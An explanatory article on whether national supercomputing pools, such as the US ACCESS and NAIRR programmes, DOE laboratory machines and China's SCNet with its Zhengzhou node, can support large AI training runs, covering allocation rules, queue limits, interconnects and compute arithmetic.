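# Pooled National Supercomputers and Access to Frontier AI Training

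## What a national computing pool is and what training a large model requires

A national computing pool is a set of large computers, usually at several universities and state laboratories, that a country offers to its researchers through a common system of access. Governments paid for most of these machines to simulate things like weather, molecules, nuclear weapons and the growth of galaxies, and many now also want to train AI models on them. A large model normally trains as one job, for weeks or months, on chips that keep exchanging results. Whether a pool can train such a model therefore depends on how much of the pool one job can occupy and for how long. The pool's total computing power can mislead, because in some pools the machines are linked only by a website where people apply to use them.

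### Public supercomputers and how people get time on them

A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, at one site. A very fast network, the interconnect, links them so that they can work on a single problem together. Most of the arithmetic now happens on accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the GPU, which began as a graphics chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey of some 500 machines, estimates that Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has about 38,000 accelerators and cost $600 million. The accelerator count works out to four per node.

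Public bodies own most of the famous supercomputers. In November 2026 they owned the top five machines in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). These were LineShine in Shenzhen, then El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora at American national laboratories, then JUPITER at Jülich in Germany. Of the next five, the Italian energy firm Eni owned two and Microsoft one, according to the list in the Russian trade magazine Открытые системы, *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). The ranking is a decent guide to public machines but a poor one to private machines, because entry is voluntary and, as Pilz and colleagues point out, a company gains little by taking a cluster off paid work to run the test.

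The users are mostly academics and laboratory scientists, with some companies, and they get time in stages. In the United States, researchers can apply to ACCESS, which allocates time on university machines funded by the National Science Foundation. Successful applicants receive an allocation of credits to exchange for machine time. ACCESS's *Project Types* lists four sizes of allocation. The smallest gives 400,000 credits for a brief overview of the work, and the next gives 1.5 million for a one-page proposal. For 3 million credits, the researcher writes up to three pages and a panel judges the scientific merit. Anyone who needs more writes up to ten pages for a panel that considers requests only every six months. According to ACCESS's *For Researchers*, the smallest allocation can be approved in one or two business days, and projects must file a progress report before they receive the second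 half of their credits.

An allocation gives a researcher a budget of computing time but doesn't reserve any nodes. To use it, the researcher writes a short script stating how many nodes the job needs and for how long, and submits it to the batch queue, where jobs wait until enough nodes are free. Frontier has its own application process, but its queue is typical, and the rules are in the *Frontier User Guide* from OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs the machine. The scheduler runs small, short jobs on nodes that would otherwise sit idle while a large job waits for enough of them. This favours small jobs, but the Department of Energy wants Frontier to run large ones, so OLCF treats any job of 5,645 nodes or more as if it had waited eight days longer than it has. OLCF deducts nodes multiplied by hours from the allocation, so running a job on six nodes for one hour uses six node-hours, or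 24 accelerator-hours, even if the program leaves most of each node idle.

Frontier's time limits are awkward for AI training. A company that owns its cluster can run one job for months, but Frontier's main queue limits jobs to 12 hours, or two hours if they use fewer than 92 nodes. A separate queue allows 24 hours on at most 64 nodes. Unless OLCF granted an exception, a two-month training run would have to be split into about 120 jobs in the main queue, saving its state before each cut-off and reloading it at the next start. Projects can request an exception or a reservation of nodes, but OLCF charges for the whole reserved window and cancels the reservation if activity stays below half for 30 minutes.

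### Three things called pooling

People use the word "pool" for three arrangements that do very different things for a training run.

A *shared portal* lets researchers apply in one place for time on many machines. On ACCESS, for example, a researcher uses one account and one application to get credits, exchanges them for time on a particular machine, then logs in to that machine and waits in its queue. The portal reduces paperwork and gives access to researchers whose universities have no such machines, but it doesn't increase the size of the largest job they can run.

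With a *shared scheduler*, a researcher submits a job to the pool, and software picks a machine with the right chips and enough free nodes. This shortens waits and fills idle machines. A thousand small jobs can spread across the country, but each still runs inside one machine, so a model that needs 10,000 accelerators needs a site with that many.

Only a *joint run* uses several machines on one job at the same time. *Computational Grids* (2025), a 1990s text that appeared online that year, calls this "distributed supercomputing" and says its purpose is to solve problems too big for any single system. It also identifies the first difficulty, which is getting scarce and expensive machines free at the same time.

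Most national pools are shared portals or shared schedulers. Joint runs have stayed rare, and the best account of why comes from a project called CosmoGrid. Starting in 2007, astronomers tried to simulate the formation of dark matter structures, with about 8.6 billion particles, on machines in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Espoo and Tokyo at once. Using a single supercomputer would have required its entire capacity for several months, and *Simulating the universe on an intercontinental grid of supercomputers* (2010) reports that probably no centre would have agreed to this.

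The physics and the networking eventually worked well. In a run of about eight hours across the three European machines, each step took only about 9% longer than on the Amsterdam machine alone (Groen, Rieder and Portegies Zwart, *High performance cosmological simulations on a grid of supercomputers*, 2011). Booking the machines was harder. *From Thread to Transcontinental Computer* (Groen and Portegies Zwart, 2015) describes a different method at every centre. Amsterdam took reservations by telephone. Espoo could set up a dedicated queue, which locked out all other users. Edinburgh had no advance booking, so the team submitted a huge job just before a maintenance break and scheduled the other sites for when they guessed the break would end. Tokyo was too busy to reserve, so the team chained jobs end to end there. They never managed a full-size run on all four machines. According to the 2015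 paper, nobody had yet linked more than a handful of major computers to solve one large problem.

CosmoGrid's program also needed unusually little communication between sites. A step took about 100 seconds, and the sites had to exchange only about 10 gigabits in that time. *High Performance Gravitational N-body Simulations on a Planet-wide Distributed Supercomputer* (2011), from the same line of work, warns that computing over such distances suits only certain algorithms. It does not suit ordinary AI training.

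### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training sets them by repeating a short cycle:

1. Take a batch of data, for instance a few million words of text.
2. Have the model predict each next word, and measure how wrong the predictions are.
3. Calculate the gradient: for every parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter moved slightly.
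4. Move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.
5. Repeat with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times.

In its simplest form, the fourth step is *new parameters = old parameters − η × g*, where *g* is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the size of the move.

Training a large model on one accelerator would take centuries, so engineers divide each batch of data among thousands of them. Each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its share of the data. The groups then average their gradients, *g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n*, and all make the same update. In the standard method, no group can start the next step until the average is complete, because the copies would otherwise diverge. The slowest chip therefore limits the speed of the whole training run, and a broken network link can halt it.

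For a model with 70 billion parameters, a gradient stored at 16 bits per number fills 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending it once over a 10-gigabit line of the kind CosmoGrid used would take nearly two minutes, while a large training run completes a whole step in seconds. Inside JUPITER, each node has four links of 200 gigabits per second, according to the specification in Открытые системы, and thousands of nodes send their pieces at once. Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange results less often, but the standard method assumes a single machine with a very good network.

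Limited memory adds more traffic between chips. The same 140 gigabytes of parameters do not fit in the 80 gigabytes of an H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard for comparison, so engineers also split each copy of the model into parts, which exchange intermediate results within every step. The problem is worst on older public machines. Around 2023 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, had the use of nearly all of Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge. Summit's chips had so little memory that a model had to be spread over a great many of them, and Quentin Anthony of EleutherAI told Data Center Dynamics that "you're just killed by communication costs". The interconnect therefore matters as much as the chips, and a chip count alone can overstate what a machine can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, notes that some GPU clusters lack the network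 that the most demanding AI work needs.

### The units

A **FLOP** is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. **FLOP/s**, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed, and one exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A machine that sustained one exaflop/s would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

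A speed figure means little without the **precision**, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Simulations often need 64 bits (FP64) because small rounding errors accumulate. AI training can use 16 (FP16) or even 8 (FP8), and shorter numbers also take less memory and move faster. The TOP500 ranks machines by a 64-bit test, on which LineShine reaches 2.198 exaflop/s and El Capitan 1.809. El Capitan leads on a companion test that allows lower precision, with 16.7 exaflop/s, while TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* puts LineShine at 7.92. Similarly, Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, is close to Microsoft's Eagle at 64 bits, but Pilz and colleagues put Eagle at nearly seven times Fugaku's speed at 8 bits.

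An **H100 equivalent** (H100e) is a common unit for measuring machines built from different chips. A machine's H100e count is its peak speed divided by that of one H100, which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Frontier's 38,000 accelerators come to about 14,600 H100e at 16 bits but only about 7,300 at 8 bits, because an H100 doubles its speed at 8 bits and Frontier's chips do not. Pilz and colleagues use both conventions in different places and warn that the unit gives only a general sense of scale.

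Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak speed. **Utilisation** is the share of that speed a training run achieves, which is reduced by the time chips spend waiting for memory and for each other. Pilz and colleagues assume a utilisation of 40%. A thousand H100s have a 16-bit peak of one exaflop/s, so at 40% utilisation they would complete the run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

### From scientific grids to company clusters

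The idea of a national pool predates the AI boom. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation paid four institutions to build TeraGrid. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's announcement, *NSF Pledges $35 Million for a Distributed Terascale Facility* (2001), puts the award at $53 million; the headline reverses the digits. The clusters were to "operate as a single distributed facility" over a 40-gigabit network, with a combined 13.6 teraflop/s, including 8 in Illinois and about 4 in San Diego. A single H100 now exceeds that total at 64 bits. *$150 Million TeraGrid Award Heralds New Era for Scientific Computing* (2005) reported a further $150 million, and *Towards Parallel Computing on the Internet* counted nine sites and 102 teraflop/s by about 2006. TeraGrid closed in 2011, and ACCESS descends from it. In Europe, DEISA joined eleven national centres in seven countries by a shared network, which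 CosmoGrid's European runs used. PRACE later let scientists across the continent apply for time on the largest national machines. These pools were first discussed as single large computers, but what lasted was mostly the shared portal.

In those years and for some time after, the state's machines were also the best ones for AI. Pilz and colleagues list the leading AI supercomputer as Summit in 2019 and 2020, a Chinese state machine in 2021 and Frontier in 2022 and 2023. A Meta cluster of about 25,000 H100s had passed Frontier by June 2024, and by March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The public share of the computing they traced fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. They traced only a tenth to a fifth of what exists, and governments disclose more than companies do, so the true public share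 is probably lower. Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American companies alone owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Money explains most of the change, but states also replace their machines more slowly. State programmes take five to ten years from one major system to the next, Data Center Dynamics noted, while cloud companies go through several generations of chips. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the Japanese centre that runs Fugaku, hoped to narrow the gap by buying smaller commercial systems between major ones, for a few hundred million dollars each.

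## Official records: China's National Supercomputing Internet

China's National Supercomputing Internet, or SCNet, is a website where researchers and companies get time on supercomputers and AI clusters around the country. According to official reports from July 2026, it has more than 3.5 million CPU cores and 250,000 GPUs. One site in Zhengzhou, in central China, has more than 100,000 accelerators. For training a large model, that site matters far more than the wider network.

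### From research grid to online shop

SCNet's predecessor was CNGrid, an academic grid like TeraGrid. *超算互联网白皮书* (2024), a white paper by the consortium behind SCNet (超算互联网联合体), says CNGrid opened in December 2005 with eight sites and 18 teraflop/s. By 2022 it had 22 sites, 871 petaflop/s and more than 7,000 research teams as users. In 2017 the national supercomputing centre in Jinan proposed joining the six national centres of the time into one "supercomputing internet". The Ministry of Science and Technology started building it on 17 April 2023.

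According to the white paper, Chinese supercomputers had topped the world rankings eleven times but had little software, much of it foreign, and foreign restrictions on technology had made relying on it dangerous. The consortium wanted supercomputing centres to sell working applications instead of bare machine time, and to sell them to factories and drug companies as well as universities. It modelled the platform on online shopping. When the platform opened to the public in Tianjin on 11 April 2024, it had over 3,200 products from more than 200 providers, according to Xinhua's *China launches national supercomputing network to boost digital economy* (2024).

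It is harder to say which machines SCNet links. The consortium aimed to connect every national supercomputing centre, of which China has more than ten, along with regional and industrial ones. The centres in Wuxi, Tianjin, Shenzhen and Jinan took part in the preparatory research. But *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (师 and 郭, 2026), in the provincial newspaper Henan Daily, gives totals of 3.5 million cores and 250,000 GPUs without a breakdown by site. In April, China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) put the totals at over 3 million cores and 200,000 GPUs. Zhengzhou added about 40,000 accelerators between the two reports, so it probably accounts for most of the growth in GPUs.

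The ministry guides SCNet, but a company runs it. The platform's privacy policy, 曙光智算's *隐私政策声明* (2026), names 曙光智算 as the operator since January 2026, replacing a Tianjin firm. The new operator's name begins with 曙光, the Chinese name of Sugon, a computer manufacturer affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chik reported in the South China Morning Post that Sugon also made the accelerators in Zhengzhou. The consortium, which had grown from 22 founding members to 82 by January 2024, drafts technical standards and is meant to certify operators. A national engineering centre for high-performance computers chairs it, and the centre's director, Li Jun, is also Sugon's chairman, according to 赵's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！* (2026). Sugon is therefore involved in both the hardware and the body that sets the rules, and much of the published information about SCNet comes from the company.

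### What a user does

A new user registers with a name, an email address and a phone number, and accepts the user agreement, 曙光智算's *超算互联网平台用户协议* (2026). Users must be adults, and some services require a further identity check. Like a cloud provider, SCNet sells AI computing, simulation time, storage and whole servers, and its app store offers ready-to-run software. Users can also call language models that the platform hosts, without managing accelerators themselves.

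People who submit their own jobs don't have to choose a machine. In the design that 超算互联网联合体 set out in 2024, a scheduler does the following:

1. It works out what the job needs, such as the type of chip, the software and the amount of memory.
2. It checks which centres have suitable machines free, and at what price.
3. It prepares the data and software at the chosen centre and starts the job there.
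4. It follows the job's progress and returns the results.

师 and 郭 describe this matching as working by July 2026, and compare it to turning on a tap. But China's centres use chips from Nvidia, Huawei, Hygon, Cambricon and several other makers, and these need different programming tools. The white paper lists "compile once, run everywhere" among the problems still to solve. Until it is solved, a program written for one maker's chips may need rewriting before it runs on another's, and no single job can treat the 250,000 GPUs as interchangeable.

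SCNet charges by usage, measured for AI work in card-hours (one accelerator for one hour). With the July launch in Zhengzhou, it began giving each new user 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens of language-model use and 500 gigabytes of storage, a package that 赵 values at about 1,000 yuan. Filling in a research profile brings another 20 card-hours, and so does each friend who joins, up to a limit of 1,000. Teams that submit examples of their AI work can apply for up to "thousand-card" computing power, though the announcement doesn't say for how long.

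Two hundred card-hours will run one accelerator for a little over eight days, or an eight-accelerator server for 25 hours. That is enough to test a program or adapt a small model, but far too little for serious training. An AI institute in Henan, which is building a database of immune targets for common Chinese cancers, told 师 and 郭 that one of its training runs took about 500 GPUs and 400,000 card-hours. That is 33 days on all 500 GPUs, and 2,000 times the new-user gift.

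SCNet's user agreement requires users to pay and mentions no scientific review, whereas ACCESS reviews requests and then provides computing time for free. A small company with money can therefore start quickly on SCNet, but a laboratory with a good idea and little money depends on promotions and grants. Henan subsidises smaller firms with computing vouchers worth up to 50 million yuan a year in total.

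SCNet's privacy policy treats model parameters as the user's own data, and 曙光智算 promises not to look at them unless the law requires it, there is a public emergency, a separate written agreement allows it, or the user asks it to fix a fault. The exception for legal requirements is broad. The user agreement also forbids users from spreading negative publicity about SCNet. This makes the service hard to judge from outside, because customers with complaints about queues or broken jobs have a contractual reason to keep quiet.

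SCNet had more than 1.4 million registered users by July 2026, above the consortium's goal of about a million. The total is a poor measure of how many people compute on it. The operator may close an account after a year without a login but is not required to, and someone who signed up just to look around counts the same as a laboratory that runs jobs daily.

### The core node in Zhengzhou

The Zhengzhou site, which SCNet calls its core node, began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with over 30,000 Chinese-made accelerators and reached 60,000 on 14 April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). In July, officials at an AI conference in Zhengzhou announced its full opening, with more than 100,000 accelerators. Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026) dates the announcement to Wednesday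 8 July. The ninth is more likely, since that is the date in both 赵 and *Entra en funcionamiento el «nodo central» de la red nacional de supercomputación* (2026), from Diario del Pueblo, the Spanish edition of the People's Daily.

The machine is the Sugon 8000, also sold as the Dawning 8000. Its servers sit in tanks of liquid that boils at 50°C and carries heat away as vapour. Water from a nearby lake cools the system. Its chips handle both high-precision simulation and AI work, so a project that needs both can stay on one system. The site also schedules work for the rest of SCNet.

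Nearly all of these numbers come from the same few sources, so agreement between outlets is weak confirmation. Xinhua and the South China Morning Post both took the April count from state television, and China Daily took it from Sugon. Global Times repeated the July figure from the Securities Times, a state-owned financial newspaper. Reporters from Henan Daily visited the hall on 16 July and saw the cabinets running, but they could not have counted the working chips that way. The most interesting second source is the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry. *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* (赵, 2026) reported that the commission's spokesperson told a press conference on 31 July that "tens of thousands" of Chinese AI chips were running stably in Zhengzhou. The spokesperson may have been speaking loosely, or SCNet may have installed 100,000 accelerators but not yet got all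 of them working, which would be normal for a machine that had more than tripled in five months. In late September, *国家超算互联网核心节点，央视《超级工程》开播* (赵, 2026), a report on the launch of a state television documentary about the machine, again gave the total as over 100,000 and included a photograph supplied by Sugon.

Some of the publicity is wrong. 师 and 郭 call the machine the world's only single cluster with 100,000 accelerators, but xAI's Colossus already had twice as many in 2025.

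The machine's speed is harder to find than its size. The nearest thing to a figure comes from Henan's provincial television. 大象新闻's *六网织未来* (2026) puts the peak computing power at the equivalent of all humanity calculating for 200 years. Suppose this means that the machine does in one second what eight billion people would do in 200 years, at one calculation a second each. Two hundred years is 6.3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the peak would be

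*8 × 10⁹ × 6.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s*, or 50 exaflop/s.

That fits what Sugon has said about other hardware. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* reports over 5 exaflop/s for a system of 10,240 accelerators, so ten of those systems would also reach 50 exaflop/s. Neither source gives the precision. If the 50 exaflop/s figure is for 16-bit numbers, the Zhengzhou machine has the peak speed of about 50,000 H100s, and if it is for 8-bit numbers, about 25,000. This is a rough estimate based on a television slogan, but it suggests that the machine's 100,000 cards are much slower than 100,000 H100s.

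Sugon spent three years developing the machine's interconnect, ScaleFabric, which China Daily describes as China's first domestic network of the type that moves data between processors with very little delay. An engineer at the node told Henan Daily that it can manage all 100,000 accelerators as one system. The largest single job in the published accounts, a simulation of atoms run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, used 45,000. This is good evidence that one user can get a very large part of the machine at once, which the CosmoGrid astronomers doubted any centre would allow for months. It is weaker evidence about AI training, which may put different demands on the network and has to run for much longer than a demonstration.

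### "East Data, West Computing"

SCNet is separate from "East Data, West Computing", a larger policy on where China builds its data centres, though people often confuse the two. Most of the demand for computing is in the rich eastern cities, while the west has cheaper land, cooler weather and plenty of wind and solar power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence think tank, compares the policy to China's earlier schemes for moving water, electricity and gas across the country. The policy began on 17 February 2022 with eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. The hubs had drawn 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by 2024. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, does much of the coordination.

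The policy covers ordinary commercial data centres as well as AI, and most of their capacity is not for sale on SCNet. One of the ten clusters is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI sites. Zhengzhou is not one of the eight hubs, but Zhang Kun, a researcher at the Henan Academy of Social Sciences, told 师 and 郭 that it lies at their geometric centre, with a network latency of no more than five milliseconds to most major Chinese cities.

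The two schemes overlap and are getting closer. The consortium wanted SCNet to share rules for scheduling, billing and data transfer with "East Data, West Computing", whose planned fast links between hubs would also help SCNet move data. The planning ministry now treats SCNet as a core part of the national computing network, one of six infrastructure networks it is building alongside those for water and energy. Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* describes a separate national platform, which joins up provincial platforms and had just over 1,000 registered companies in mid-2025. Totals for "China's computing network" can refer to any of these, and the computing power of the eight hubs is sometimes mistaken for SCNet's.

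### What SCNet offers a large training run

SCNet is a shared portal and, by official accounts, a shared scheduler, but those accounts don't show it running one training job across several sites. 超算互联网联合体 (the Supercomputing Internet Consortium) asked for a mechanism to send different stages of a project, or different tasks within a stage, to different centres. That would suit a drug company that wants to screen molecules in one city and simulate the best ones in another, but training a single model is harder to split this way.

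Connections between the centres were already quite good by 2024. Jinan and Qingdao had a link of about 500 kilometres with a delay of around five milliseconds, and a 100-gigabit-per-second network built on China's Future Network Test Facility joined Wuxi, Qingdao, Guangzhou and Beijing. But sending the gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model once at that speed would take about 11 seconds, longer than many training steps. A customer who could get 45,000 accelerators on the Zhengzhou machine would also have little reason to combine smaller machines in four cities.

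The official records name no large language model trained on SCNet, though they describe several things that a reader could mistake for one. The platform hosts thousands of open-source models, according to Xinhua, but hosting a finished model takes far less computing than training it. A geology model called Kunshu came from the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou, which has its own, older machine, Songshan. Hanso mentions DeepSeek-R1 in the Wuhu cluster of "East Data, West Computing", but it was deployed there, not trained. The achievements that 赵 lists for the core node in September are simulations of materials, turbulence and the brain. SCNet's own scientific agent also serves researchers, by planning their computing tasks. Someone may well have trained a language model in Zhengzhou without announcing it, but the operators have publicised the machine heavily, including with a four-part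 documentary, and would probably have mentioned a prominent model.

China's leading models come from companies that train on their own clusters. The consortium expected this, writing in its white paper that small and medium-sized users tend to rent public computing, while large ones usually build their own because they worry about interruptions, supply and data security. The cancer researchers in Henan had already had training interrupted on rented commercial machines when providers took chips back or other jobs jumped the queue. They now hope that the core node will let them run several projects at once. At 500 GPUs a run, SCNet could serve dozens of such groups at the same time. A company training a frontier model would want most of the Zhengzhou machine to itself for months, and SCNet has published no terms for that.

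## Official records: the United States' research and laboratory computers

The United States has two separate systems of public computing for AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared portal that gives many people small amounts of computing on university machines and donated commercial services. The Department of Energy owns much larger machines at its national laboratories and holds its own competitions, which award far more computing to far fewer people. NSF's latest funding for NAIRR, $35 million over five years, pays for coordination and buys no computers for research. The largest planned AI machines are at the laboratories, where chip companies are paying for part of them.

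### How NAIRR grew

In 2020 Congress called for a task force to plan a national AI resource. The task force's final report, in January 2023, proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. A year later NSF began a much smaller two-year pilot that relied on machines it already funded and on whatever other agencies and companies would contribute.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 13 partner agencies and 28 private contributors. Few of the agencies contributed computers. The Department of Agriculture, for example, offered its 2022 farm census, and the patent office offered datasets. The Energy Department gave time on Summit, the Oak Ridge machine whose small memory had frustrated EleutherAI, but Oak Ridge shut it down in November 2024.

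Companies gave more of the computing. According to NSF, Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Including the other partners that gave a dollar value for their gifts, the total is about $57 million. Some offers were much smaller. Anthropic, for example, offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change. Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, described its gift in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) as one million hours on H100s.

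The pilot reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, put the total at about 900 a year later. NAIRR has also supported some 6,000 students. Demand is clearly growing, but these totals count a class that used a few GPUs for two weeks the same as a team that used hundreds for a year.

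The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it going, and on 1 September announced an award of up to $35 million to San Diego for a NAIRR Operations Center. San Diego's partner is the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin. The two will build a single national portal, train and support users, and work with the agencies and companies that supply computing. They will also take over parts of the pilot that separate teams now run.

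NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) sets out the terms. NSF will not pay the center to buy or operate the machines researchers use, to do its own research, or to hold competitions for new machines. It will review the center's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years. The budget of $7 million a year is for staff and software, which could make NAIRR much easier to use but would not add accelerators.

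### Who pays for new university machines

NSF's next programme, described in *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), offers about $100 million for groups of universities, states, companies and charities to set up regional centres. NSF expects to make about ten awards per round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years. It will pay for technical staff, training and coordination, but here too each group must find all the money for its computers or cloud services. A state that has already raised funds for a machine gets help running it, but a poorer state may be unable to apply. The first deadline was 4 November 2026.

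NSF still pays for some hardware. Its largest current project is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility at TACC, which has its own construction budget of $457 million. The main machine, Horizon, was planned with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. Bruch quotes TACC's director, Dan Stanzione, as saying that the facility will provide the computing NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale". Horizon would be a big addition for them, but its computing time also has to serve physics, chemistry and the other fields NSF supports.

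Private charity now pays for university computing on a similar scale. NCSA (2026), the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, announced a $334 million grant from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The grant is more than nine times the award for NAIRR's operations center. NCSA will use it to buy and run a Blackwell system called Garnet, due in mid-2027. Garnet will join the foundation's network of research computers, which also includes Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago.

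### One application

A biologist who wants to train a model on microscope images would start on NAIRR's website. The project must have an AI component, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Most machines are open to non-citizens. Universities, non-profits and government laboratories can apply, as can startups and small businesses with federal grants, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

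The rest of the process is set out in Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a guide for applicants:

1. The biologist writes a proposal of up to three pages. It covers the scientific goal, the computing needed, the support needed and the team's experience. The computing estimate should rest on trial runs, and a common mistake is not showing the arithmetic.
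2. At least two reviewers read it, in rounds held about once a month. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's priorities, can start at once and actually needs the resource.
3. A committee matches successful proposals to machines and may change the amount or the machine. Every supplier has a representative on the committee, including the companies. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies.
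4. The biologist hears within three months and then spends one to three weeks getting set up.
5. The team has 12 months to use the time. It must file progress reports and make its research products openly available.

The promised wait was shorter for the first call, in January 2024, when the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) said that applicants would hear every two weeks. NAIRR has since added start-up projects for beginners, which give access to one resource for up to three months. The form is short, and the decision comes within two weeks. According to Texas Tech University's slides, *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), the amount applicants can request for these projects is capped.

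Successful applicants get computing but no money for salaries or equipment, and NAIRR expects them to have other funding for the research. This makes NAIRR most useful to people who already have a grant. A lecturer without a grant at a small college could get GPUs for a class, but would struggle to pay a student to do research with them.

Some of the same machines are available through ACCESS, the older NSF portal that uses credits. ACCESS accepts projects from any field, led by anyone at graduate-student level or above. A researcher turned down by one portal may therefore get time on the same GPUs through the other.

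### What a grant comes to in accelerator-hours

NAIRR sets no fixed upper limit on a request, and its suppliers measure time in different units, so grants are hard to compare. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class of 150 students who each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks. That is 3,000 GPU-hours, or 96,000 credits on Jetstream2, a research cloud in Indiana. Each student needs only half an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, so the class uses about 1,500 A100-hours.

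The published limits at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which isn't part of NAIRR, are a rough guide to how much computing time a small research project might get. UCAR, which manages the centre, allows 1,500 GPU-hours for exploratory work and 2,500 for a small project with an NSF grant. The larger amount would run one eight-GPU server for 13 days.

An upper bound on the average NAIRR grant comes from counting the machines. The federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues list have 1,360 H100-class accelerators at five sites. Running without a break, they would provide

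*1,360 × 8,760 hours ≈ 11.9 million accelerator-hours a year.*

NAIRR has taken on roughly 360 teams a year. If those teams had all 1,360 accelerators to themselves, each would get about 33,000 accelerator-hours, or fewer than four accelerators for a year. The average from these chips must be lower, because ACCESS users and others share the machines. Older GPUs and company donations would add some hours. Voltage Park's million hours, for instance, equals all 1,360 chips running for a month.

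Thirty-three thousand hours is plenty for adapting an existing model or testing how one behaves. But it is only about 8% of the 400,000 card-hours that the cancer researchers in Henan needed for a single training run, though Chinese cards are probably slower. The largest H100-class machine on the list, TACC's Vista, has 608 accelerators and could give a single project about 440,000 hours in a month. NAIRR could therefore in principle host a run of that size, but only by shutting all other users out of Vista for most of a month.

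### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department's best-known science machines are Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, near Chicago. El Capitan, at Livermore in California, is faster but mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme. A fourth centre, NERSC in Berkeley, mostly serves scientists whose research the department already funds.

Researchers can get time on Frontier and Aurora in three ways. The largest is INCITE, an annual competition for about 60% of the time, open to researchers in any country and at companies as well as universities. Reviewers judge the science, and the computing centres check that applicants' software can make good use of such a large machine. A second competition, ALCC, favours work close to the department's missions, such as energy and national security. The centres' directors allocate the rest, often to teams preparing for one of the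 competitions.

INCITE awards are much larger than NAIRR's. Frontier's 38,000 accelerators could provide about 330 million accelerator-hours a year, so INCITE's share is about 200 million. INCITE has supported around 80 projects a year across both laboratories. Even if all 80 shared Frontier alone, each would average 2.5 million accelerator-hours. Frontier's chips are slower than H100s, so at 16 bits this is equivalent to just under a million H100-hours, nearly 30 times the upper bound for an average NAIRR grant. A university team with a strong case for a large training run would therefore do better to apply to the laboratories, though it would have to accept the batch queue and its time limits.

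### The Genesis Mission and the new AI machines

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to link the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models into one platform for research. The laboratories have begun trying to train a single model across several of their machines.

The mission started without a defined budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and will cover research awards, datasets and research facilities. It is unclear how much will go to computers. Kratsios also said that total federal spending on research would fall in 2027,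 so at least part of the $5 billion may come at the expense of other science.

The department had already announced its largest AI machines a month before the executive order:

| Machine | Laboratory | Main companies | Planned hardware | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | No firm date at announcement |
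| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, Oracle, HPE | AMD MI355X GPUs | Early 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430X GPUs | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |

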